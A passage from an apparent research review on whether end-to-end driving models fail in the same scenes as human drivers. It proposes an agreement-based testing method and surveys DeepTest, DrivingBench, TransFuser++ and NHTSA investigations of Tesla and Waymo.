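3. Run the model on every scene, and show people the same frames for the same time.
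4. Sort the scenes into shared failures, model-only failures, failures by people alone, and successes. Calculate κ at each level of difficulty.
5. For each shared failure, use causally filtered attention maps to find out whether the model and the people missed the same cue.

The tolerance in the first step should depend on where the error would take the car. If a model's output is wrong by an amount e, measured in the same units as 1/r, and the error lasts for a time t at speed v, the car drifts sideways by about

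y = ½ · e · (v·t)²

A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. At 72 km/h it travels 40 metres in two seconds, so a curvature error of 0.0011 per metre is enough to take it to the edge of the lane in that time. For a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase and a steering ratio of 15, that is an error of about 2.6 degrees at the steering wheel. At 36 km/h, it would take an error of about 10 degrees to reach the edge in the same time. The fixed limit of five degrees that Mohseni and colleagues used to test their failure monitor would therefore be too lenient at 72 km/h and too strict at 36 km/h.

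The second step works best at levels of difficulty where people sometimes fail. Klein and colleagues point out that if people succeed in exactly half of the trials, κ gives the share of copied results regardless of the network's accuracy. A fog density at which half the viewers miss the bend would meet this condition and is also a natural way to define a perceptual limit.

The third step is the hardest. A network like PilotNet processes one frame at a time, so people should see a still image. If the network is recurrent, people should see the same clip it does. But a network has no equivalent of human viewing time, so any viewing time chosen for people is partly arbitrary. Hu and colleagues allowed 200 milliseconds, much less than a driver normally has, which understates human ability and makes the standard easier for the machine to meet.

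*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a 2026 hazard-detection experiment, offers a template for tests that use video. Viewers saw a noise pattern for a quarter of a second, then one to five seconds of real road video, and pressed a key to report whether the hazard was on the left or right. The clip stopped when they answered or when the driver in the video reacted to the hazard. A steering test could replace the keys with a steering wheel and keep the early stop, because later frames would show what the driver did.

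Every clip in that experiment contained a hazard, so viewers knew to expect one. This design suits a comparison with an attentive driver but would hide failures of attention. To rule out inattention, researchers could tell a second group where to look and give them more time. If these viewers still cannot make out the bend, the failure is strictly perceptual.

Recorded video also does not respond to the viewer's steering. Someone who turns the wheel slightly too far cannot see the error and correct it, so the test should count only the first steering movement. A driving simulator would allow corrections, but the person's view would differ from the model's as soon as they steered differently.

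An eye tracker could record where people looked, but a late glance would not prove a late response. In *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior*, people in a simulated driving task were slower to move their eyes when they had to steer away from something than when they had to steer towards it, but they were no slower to turn the wheel.

It makes sense to sort the scenes using several viewers and count a human failure only if most of them fail. If each of five viewers has a 30% chance of failing in a scene, at least three will fail about 16% of the time, so one careless viewer rarely decides the result. κ should be calculated between the model and each viewer separately and then averaged, because a majority vote is more accurate than a typical driver.

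### Finding out whether both missed the same cue

Causal filtering tests only the regions an attention map highlights, so researchers looking for a missed cue have to start from an easier version of the scene. Suppose a model and most viewers steer straight on at a foggy left-hand bend, but both take it correctly in clear weather. In the clear scene, causal filtering keeps two patches of the attention map, which cover the painted line at the edge of the road and a row of roadside posts.

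The researchers can then remove the fog from one cue at a time in the foggy version. If clearing the line alone makes both the model and the viewers take the bend, the hidden line explains both failures. If the viewers recover when they can see the line but the model recovers only when the posts are visible, the viewers and the model failed because they lacked different cues. The filtered map reduces the number of regions to test from hundreds to a handful.

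As with masking, the researchers should also clear an equally large area that contains no cue, in case the model reacts to the patch itself. They should also clear cues in pairs, in case two are redundant.

### A camera does not see what a driver sees

The main practical objection is that the model's frames are a poor substitute for a driver's view. Kim and Canny's model received images 160 pixels wide. If such an image covers 60 degrees, each pixel spans about 22 arcminutes, whereas a normal eye can resolve one arcminute. A pedestrian half a metre wide at 50 metres would fill about one and a half pixels. Viewers would probably miss the pedestrian, and the test would record a shared failure even though a driver would have seen the person in daylight.

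Researchers can test two groups of people, showing one the model's frames and the other a sharp, wide view like the one from the driver's seat.

| People with the model's frames | People with the driver's view | Likely source of the model's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Succeed | The network, because its frames contained enough information |
| Fail | Succeed | The camera, the image size or missing context |
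| Fail | Fail | A limit that drivers share |

The result in the first row is the strongest evidence the procedure can produce, because a person who steers correctly from the same frames proves that the frames contained the necessary information. When people fail, the information may have been missing or they may have overlooked it.

An ordinary screen cannot reproduce the glare of oncoming headlights, so even with the sharp view, people may see more in the laboratory than they would on the road at night. Some failures that people share with the model would then look like failures of the model alone.

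Missing context can matter as much as missing detail. *DrivingBench* (2026) describes tests in which vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones. One model, Grok, drove straight into a gate of cones and afterwards noted that the car is wider than it looks from the camera, although this was in its instructions. A person who saw only the camera images might make the same mistake, but someone used to driving the car would know its width. In another attempt, Anthropic's Fable sent a steering command 20 seconds after its last frame. To compare human perception with the model's, viewers would need to see the same outdated frame, although human drivers don't have to steer using such old images.

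### The same failure can have different causes

A high κ does not show that a model and a person process the scene in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort lists by different steps but always produce the same result. They argue that shared errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two observers use the same strategy.

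Two observers can fail at different stages. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) separates two kinds of failure with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features. The paper calls a failure perceptual if the probe cannot detect, say, a pedestrian from those features, and cognitive if the probe can but the model still answers wrongly. The same method could work on a steering model, although a successful probe would show only that the network contained the information, not that the steering layers could use it.

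This distinction may exclude many crashes from the comparison with human sight. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that in 95.9% of one end-to-end planner's simulated collisions, the planner had detected the other road user. A road user counted as detected if the planner found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so some detections may have been patchy. Still, human eyesight is the wrong standard for a collision with a road user the planner had detected.

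A model that learns by imitation may also have copied the failure from human drivers. If the drivers in its training video tended to cut a particular kind of bend, the model will cut it too, and so may the viewers in the experiment. These scenes would count as shared failures, even though better visibility would not prevent the errors. Repeating the test in clear weather would help identify copied habits, because only the failures caused by poor visibility should disappear.

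### A human-like failure is still a failure

Hu and colleagues argue that a system should recognise at least what a person can recognise. Meeting that minimum does not make it acceptable for the system to miss whatever a person would miss. A pedestrian in dark clothes is in the same danger whether or not a human driver would also have failed to see them. Radar or an infrared camera might have detected the pedestrian, and a manufacturer that relies on ordinary cameras has chosen a limit close to the human one.

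Drivers can also respond to poor visibility by slowing down. Cultrera and colleagues' constant-throttle model cannot do this, and neither can viewers who watch the same recorded frames. Both may fail at a foggy bend that a careful driver would have taken safely at half the speed. To judge the whole vehicle fairly, researchers would have to let people choose their own speed in a simulator, but they could then no longer give them identical frames.

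Sorting failures by whether people share them still helps decide what to fix. If people avoid a failure when shown the same frames, the network or its training data needs to change. If they avoid it only with a sharper view, the system needs a better camera or larger images, and if they cannot avoid it at all, it needs other sensors or a lower speed. *Safe2Drive* (2026) reports that two end-to-end models committed most of their red-light violations in daytime, when drivers can usually see the signals well, so those violations would be good candidates for testing whether people avoid them with the same frames.

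## Which failures do driving models share with human drivers?

Researchers have confirmed very few failures that driving models share with human drivers. The most convincing example is a crash in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind a tall SUV, too late for either the automated car or an attentive person to stop. Many other failures seem unique to the models, but most studies assume, without testing, that a person would have steered correctly.

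The networks in the image tests below turn pictures directly into steering commands. Some of the cars in official crash investigations use separate modules, or changed design during the period when the crashes occurred, so their crashes are weaker evidence about end-to-end steering models.

### Rain, fog and blur added to road images

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three end-to-end steering models, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in a competition run by the online school Udacity. They altered recorded road images to imitate rain, fog, blur, different lighting and small camera movements, and checked whether the models still steered acceptably.

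Nobody had driven through the altered scenes, so the team needed a rule for what counts as wrong. *DeepTest* assumes that the driver's original steering remains correct, and flags an image when

(θ − θₜ)² > λ · MSE

Here θ is the angle the driver chose in the original scene, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. λ sets the tolerance. With λ = 5, the tool flagged 6,339 cases. The researchers checked them by eye and judged the steering safe in 130 of them.

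| Change to the image | Cases flagged | Safe on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 |
| Rain | 741 | 23 |
| Combinations found by an automatic search | 820 | 46 |
| Single changes, such as brightness, blur or a shift | 330 | 27 |

The rule works badly for shifted images. If the picture moves sideways, the car appears to be off-centre, and a person would steer back towards the middle of the lane. NVIDIA used shifted images to teach PilotNet to make this correction. This may be why false alarms made up 8% of the cases for single changes but less than 1% for fog.

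The counts also depend heavily on λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 cuts the number of single-change cases from 23,391 to 3, although fog still produces 2,801. Because the tolerance grows with the network's error, a less accurate network can make larger mistakes before the tool flags them. If the published errors use the same scale as the steering output, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, Rambo can be wrong by 12.5 degrees and Epoch by almost 18.

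Rambo accounts for 4,112 of the fog cases, nearly two thirds of everything the tool flagged. The other two networks together had 336. If all three received the same foggy images, most of those images must have contained enough information to steer by. Rambo may have done so much worse because its input is the difference between successive frames, which fog shrinks by lowering contrast.

Retraining also suggests that Epoch did worse in fog because the images were unfamiliar, rather than because they lacked information it needed. Its squared error was 0.10 on the original images and 0.18 in fog. After Tian and colleagues retrained it with foggy and rainy images, its error in fog fell to 0.10. The evidence would be stronger if the training and test images came from different roads. They randomly split the altered frames of one recording between training and testing, so the retrained network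 had probably already trained on nearly identical frames.

Their filters may also imitate fog poorly, since real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. *DeepRoad* (2018) describes a later tool that uses a generative network, instead of simple filters, to produce new versions of a road scene. More realistic pictures make the test fairer, but they do not show what a human driver would have done in that weather.

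The clearest model-only failures occur when an image change too small for people to notice misleads the model, since a person who cannot see the change has no reason to steer differently.

### Asking people to judge the driving

Simulator tests also often fail a car simply for leaving its lane. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) compared this rule with the judgments of 50 people, who watched simulated drives on a screen and through a virtual reality headset and rated the drives' safety from 1 to 5. The simulators' own driving software controlled the cars, so the results apply to the rule and not to any end-to-end steering model.

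People did rate drives that broke the rule as less safe. But when the car left its lane, they rated the drive as significantly less safe if there were obstacles around, and the rule doesn't take obstacles into account. A car can also run a red light without breaking the rule, as long as it stays in its lane. Hecker and colleagues' comparison with the recorded driver can instead count a harmless choice as a failure.

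In some drives, participants could control the car's speed with a keyboard. They felt safer on average with this control, even though the software still steered and some cars still crashed. Safety ratings therefore depend on how much control people have as well as how well the car drives.

The bigger limitation is that recognising bad steering is easier than steering well. One participant wrote that the car "was driving badly compared to a human", but none of the participants had to take the same bends. Their ratings cannot show whether they would have failed too, though such ratings can help researchers decide what counts as a failure before they sort the scenes.

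### Recognising degraded pictures at a glance

The best direct comparisons between people and networks still come from object recognition. For *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 answers from 90 people who named objects in distorted or unusual pictures, each shown for only 200 milliseconds. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the picture sets.

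The short viewing time favours the networks, which looked worse in Shen and colleagues' later tests. This may be partly because those tests covered a continuous range of distortion, which can reveal weaknesses that a few fixed levels miss.

Networks trained on much more data often came closer to the human pattern of errors, but a substantial gap remained. The same may be true of steering models, but nobody seems to have tested people and a model on the same degraded road images.

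### Simulated crashes with identifiable causes

Simulated crashes are easier to explain because researchers can check everything the model received. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes typical failures of TransFuser++ in the CARLA simulator. This model learns end to end from camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements), but outputs a path and a target speed for a separate controller.

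In one night scene, TransFuser++ turns a corner and hits a pedestrian who is barely visible until the headlights reach them, a few frames before the collision. This looks like a limit a human driver would share, since the drivers in Wood and colleagues' experiment rarely recognised pedestrians dressed in black.

Zimmerlin and colleagues have another explanation. The model learned by imitating a rule-based program that is given every pedestrian's position, so the program would have braked before this pedestrian was visible. The model therefore never learned to brake for a pedestrian who suddenly appears at close range. When the researchers changed the program to brake later, with the pedestrian in plain view, models trained on its driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians.

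Both explanations could be right, since a person might also have seen the pedestrian too late. The lidar complicates the comparison because it works in the dark and may have detected the pedestrian before the camera did.

Other failures have less to do with visibility. TransFuser++ moves into the oncoming lane to get past roadworks, and it often stays there after the traffic cones leave the camera's view, although the lidar still detects them. A human driver would remember why they had changed lanes, but someone shown only the last frame might not know, so a fair test would have to include the preceding seconds.

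The model also fails to make way for emergency vehicles approaching from behind. It has no rear camera, and it cannot distinguish an ambulance from other vehicles from lidar alone. A person with the same data would fail too, but a driver in a real car has mirrors and can hear the siren. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that the remedy is a rear camera.

### Four AI models at the wheel of a Toyota

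*DrivingBench* provides unusually detailed evidence about the causes of failure, because each model had to give a reason for every command. The four models are general-purpose vision-language models, probably not trained specifically for driving. They choose the steering and speed directly from camera images, with no separate perception module, and ordinary driver-assistance software turns the wheel. They are therefore end-to-end in a loose sense, but very different from a small network like PilotNet.

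Each model had up to three attempts at a 127-metre course between cones in a car park. The delay in the table is the median time between a model's action and its next driving command.

| Model | Share of course completed, by attempt | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 s |

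Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn. The cones were visible in the images, but the models placed the lane on the wrong side of a diagonal line of cones. Sol, for example, treated a cone's colour as showing which edge of the lane it marked. Astra got through this turn both times with the same cameras, so the images evidently contained enough information, and the failures came from misinterpreting them.

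Astra's first attempt failed later, for a different reason. It sped up while the car was still going straight and then turned too late for the next bend. On its second attempt, it requested speeds of 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second, where it had previously requested up to 1.5. It also checked the camera 33 times instead of 13, and it reached the finish in under five minutes. The camera had not improved between the attempts, so the main problem the first time was planning.

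Latency made planning harder. By the time the car accepted one of Astra's commands, it had typically moved about 4 metres from where the camera had taken the picture. Fable was so slow that its commands ran out and the car stopped before the next one was ready. These stops slowed the steering, because the wheel took about 4 seconds to complete most of a turn from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling.

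The steering hardware also limited how well the models could correct mistakes. A request for full steering typically gave a turning radius of about 16 metres. At that radius, a 90-degree turn at one metre per second takes about 25 seconds, but the instructions said it would take about 60. Fable noted after its second attempt that the car had turned much further than it expected, which may be partly due to this error.

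*DrivingBench* estimates that a person at the wheel could finish the course in well under a minute, but no human drove it using the models' controls. Someone who saw a still image every five seconds and had to type a steering percentage might hit some of the same cones. Each model also had only one series of attempts, so the ranking could change if the researchers repeated the test.

### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

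The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. When the agency opened the case in October 2024, it listed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

By March 2026 the count had reached nine, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency then began an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall. Chakraborty reports in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026) that the investigation covers 3.2 million cars.

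NHTSA is concerned that when the cameras' view deteriorated, FSD did not recognise the problem, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla has since updated the system that detects poor visibility, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. Through Tesla's records, NHTSA also identified further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

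The people at the wheel of these cars did not prevent the crashes either, but this may not show a shared failure, because they may not have been watching the road. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that they did not know that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or did not know that they were responsible for stepping in. The comparison needs an attentive driver, and a supervising driver who relies on the software is a poor substitute.

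FSD's design changed during the period under investigation. Tesla's release notes describe version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, as a single end-to-end neural network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, so that car was almost certainly running the older, more modular software. NHTSA has asked Tesla which version each car was using.

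In the same letter, sent in July 2026, NHTSA asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also requested an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. If radar would have detected the vehicles that FSD missed, the crashes could have been avoidable even if no driver could have seen those vehicles in time.

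### Waymo's collisions with gates, chains and parked cars

NHTSA investigated Waymo for almost the opposite problem. The agency wrote in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". The robotaxis had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, and some had driven into construction zones or against oncoming traffic.

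Waymo's fifth-generation system combines cameras with lidar, radar and detailed maps, and it tracks other road users as separate objects, so it is not an end-to-end steering model. Poor eyesight in the human sense is therefore unlikely to explain hitting a gate. The system may, for instance, have detected the gate but not classified it as a barrier. An attention map from a camera-based network would not help find that kind of error.

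According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), Waymo's new software made collisions with gates and chains much less likely, and the whole fleet was running it by the end of December 2024. The formal recall followed in May 2025 and covered 1,212 vehicles (NHTSA, 2025).

NHTSA closed the investigation that July without further action, as Chiem reported in *Feds End Probe Into Waymo Self-Driving Cars* (2025). The agency had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

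In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* adds that the software could fail to recognise some closures. An earlier recall in 2026 covered cars that could drive into flooded lanes, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into*. People make that mistake too, because it is hard to judge the water's depth from its surface.

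In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove around the front of it. NHTSA opened an investigation based on a media report. The car had probably detected the bus because it stopped at first, so this looks more like a wrong decision than a failure to detect it.

### A pedestrian hidden behind an SUV

The best candidate for a shared failure is a Waymo crash from January 2026. Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that a pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting them. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph.

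The difference comes mostly from reaction time. If both braked at 7 m/s², the human would have started braking only about 0.3 seconds later than the car. But an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the same failure can have very different consequences.

The SUV blocked the view for both cameras and human eyes, so this limit comes from the layout of the scene rather than from human eyesight. The company whose car was involved also calculated the human result itself, assuming that the human driver would have been in the same situation. A cautious driver might have slowed down before passing the SUV. NHTSA opened its own investigation of the crash on 28 January, according to the NTSB.

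### What crash statistics can add

Crash statistics can show where automated cars do better or worse than people, but not whether the two fail in the same scenes. In *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Cars with automated driving systems were generally less likely than human-driven cars to crash in similar situations, but their odds of crashing were higher at dawn and dusk (5.25 times those of human drivers) and when turning (1.98 times).

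The result for dawn and dusk could reflect a problem with sight in changing light, or automated cars could have done a larger share of their driving at those times than human drivers did. The study's data cannot separate these explanations because they cover only crashes, not how many miles each group drove in each kind of light. The data also cover many different systems and do not separate end-to-end models from modular ones.

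Waymo's figures do account for mileage. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same cities. The robotaxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes allow a fairer comparison than raw crash counts because companies have to report minor collisions that human drivers often don't report.

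Waymo's cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still hit gates that almost any driver would avoid. Their remaining crashes need not resemble human ones, and comparing crash rates can hide this because a collision with a plainly visible object counts the same as one that nobody could have prevented.

### Shared, model-only and undecided failures

A failure is strictly model-only if people given the same view succeed, and hardly any of these cases meet that standard. On the available evidence, the model-only group includes failures caused by image changes that people cannot notice, most of the failures that *DeepTest* flagged, Waymo's collisions with clearly visible objects, and the mistakes at the first turn in *DrivingBench*. For the last three, the comparison with humans relies on someone's judgement that a person would have succeeded.

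The group of shared failures is much smaller. It includes the case of the pedestrian behind the SUV if Waymo's calculation is right. It includes the case of the emergency vehicle behind TransFuser++ only if the human driver is limited to the model's sensors, so the comparison would not excuse the same failure in a real car.

The remaining cases are undecided, and each lacks something specific.

| Undecided case | Missing information |
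|---|---|
| The densest artificial fog in *DeepTest* | Whether people can steer correctly from the altered images |
| TransFuser++ hitting a pedestrian at night | When people first notice the pedestrian in the same frames, and whether the car could still have stopped |
| TransFuser++ staying in the oncoming lane | Whether people return to their lane after watching the same few seconds |
| Late turns in *DrivingBench* | How people perform with the same delayed images and slow steering |
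| Tesla's nine crashes | The software version, the distance at which an attentive driver would have seen the hazard, and whether the driver was watching |
| Waymo cars in closed construction zones and flooded lanes | What was visible from the driver's seat, and how many human drivers made the same mistake there |
| More crashes at dawn and dusk | How far the cars drove in that light, and whether they failed to detect what they hit |

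Tesla's crashes may be the easiest to compare with human failures, because NHTSA has requested the cars' video and their speed at impact. Researchers could stop each video at several points before the crash and ask people what they can see. NHTSA wants the distances at which Tesla's software can detect hazards, but the comparison would also require the distance at which a person would have seen the same hazard. For Waymo's construction zones, researchers could count how many human drivers entered the same closures.
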